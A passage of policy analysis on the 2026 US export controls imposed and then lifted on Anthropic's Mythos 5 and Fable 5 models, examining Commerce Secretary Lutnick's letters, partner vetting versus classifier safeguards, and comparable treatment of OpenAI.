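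The list of partners had also caused friction. Anthropic gave the government the names of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and the administration approved them. The company then added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarize. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

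If those reports are accurate, officials may have restricted Fable 5 because of the jailbreak and Mythos 5 because of its users. They would then have put both in one letter for convenience, and the letter would be little evidence of whether a safeguarded version should keep the tier of the model it is built on. Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence use but didn't explain how either version created it, so his letter doesn't settle whether the reasons were separate.

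The partial relief of June 26 is hard to reconcile with a single tier that determines every restriction. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. In the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. He can hardly have meant cyber classifiers, since those partners use Mythos 5 without them. The main safeguard was presumably the list of approved users. It made nationality much less important, because the partners' foreign employees could also use the model.

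Fable 5 stayed off the market even though it had better technical safeguards than Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that the government was still wary of a public release. For those four days, officials gave more weight to vetting users than to classifiers. This was defensible because the government had a list of the Mythos 5 users and a recent report of a jailbreak in Fable 5. The decision also shows that officials were willing to set different conditions for two products with the same weights.

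When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, he referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by both models. The models' weights had presumably not changed since June 12, so his wording suggests a risk that could fall while capability stayed the same, which sounds much more like residual risk than a capability tier.

Fable 5's new classifier may explain why Lutnick lifted the controls on that model, but not why he also lifted them on Mythos 5. Anthropic had also made promises that covered both versions and its future models. It agreed to work with the government on protocols and to report malicious activity, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. Officials may also have finished securing their own systems, or given in to complaints from allies and industry. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable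 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them. A developer therefore can't assume that a better classifier is enough to get a model released.

From June 30 neither version needed a license, but the government still treated them differently in practice. Anyone in a supported country could use Fable 5 from July 1. Only some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

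OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process, without an export letter. At the White House's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the long-term default. In both cases, a model's capability seems to have drawn the attention of the government, which then bargained over who could use it and with what protections. A company in that position has little leverage because it doesn't know what standard it has to meet. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they stay out of the voluntary program.

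BIS could still publish a rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that concern it, then list them in an export-law category reserved for new technologies. BIS would then have to specify whether a model meets the definition with its safeguards on or off, which Lutnick did not settle in his three letters.
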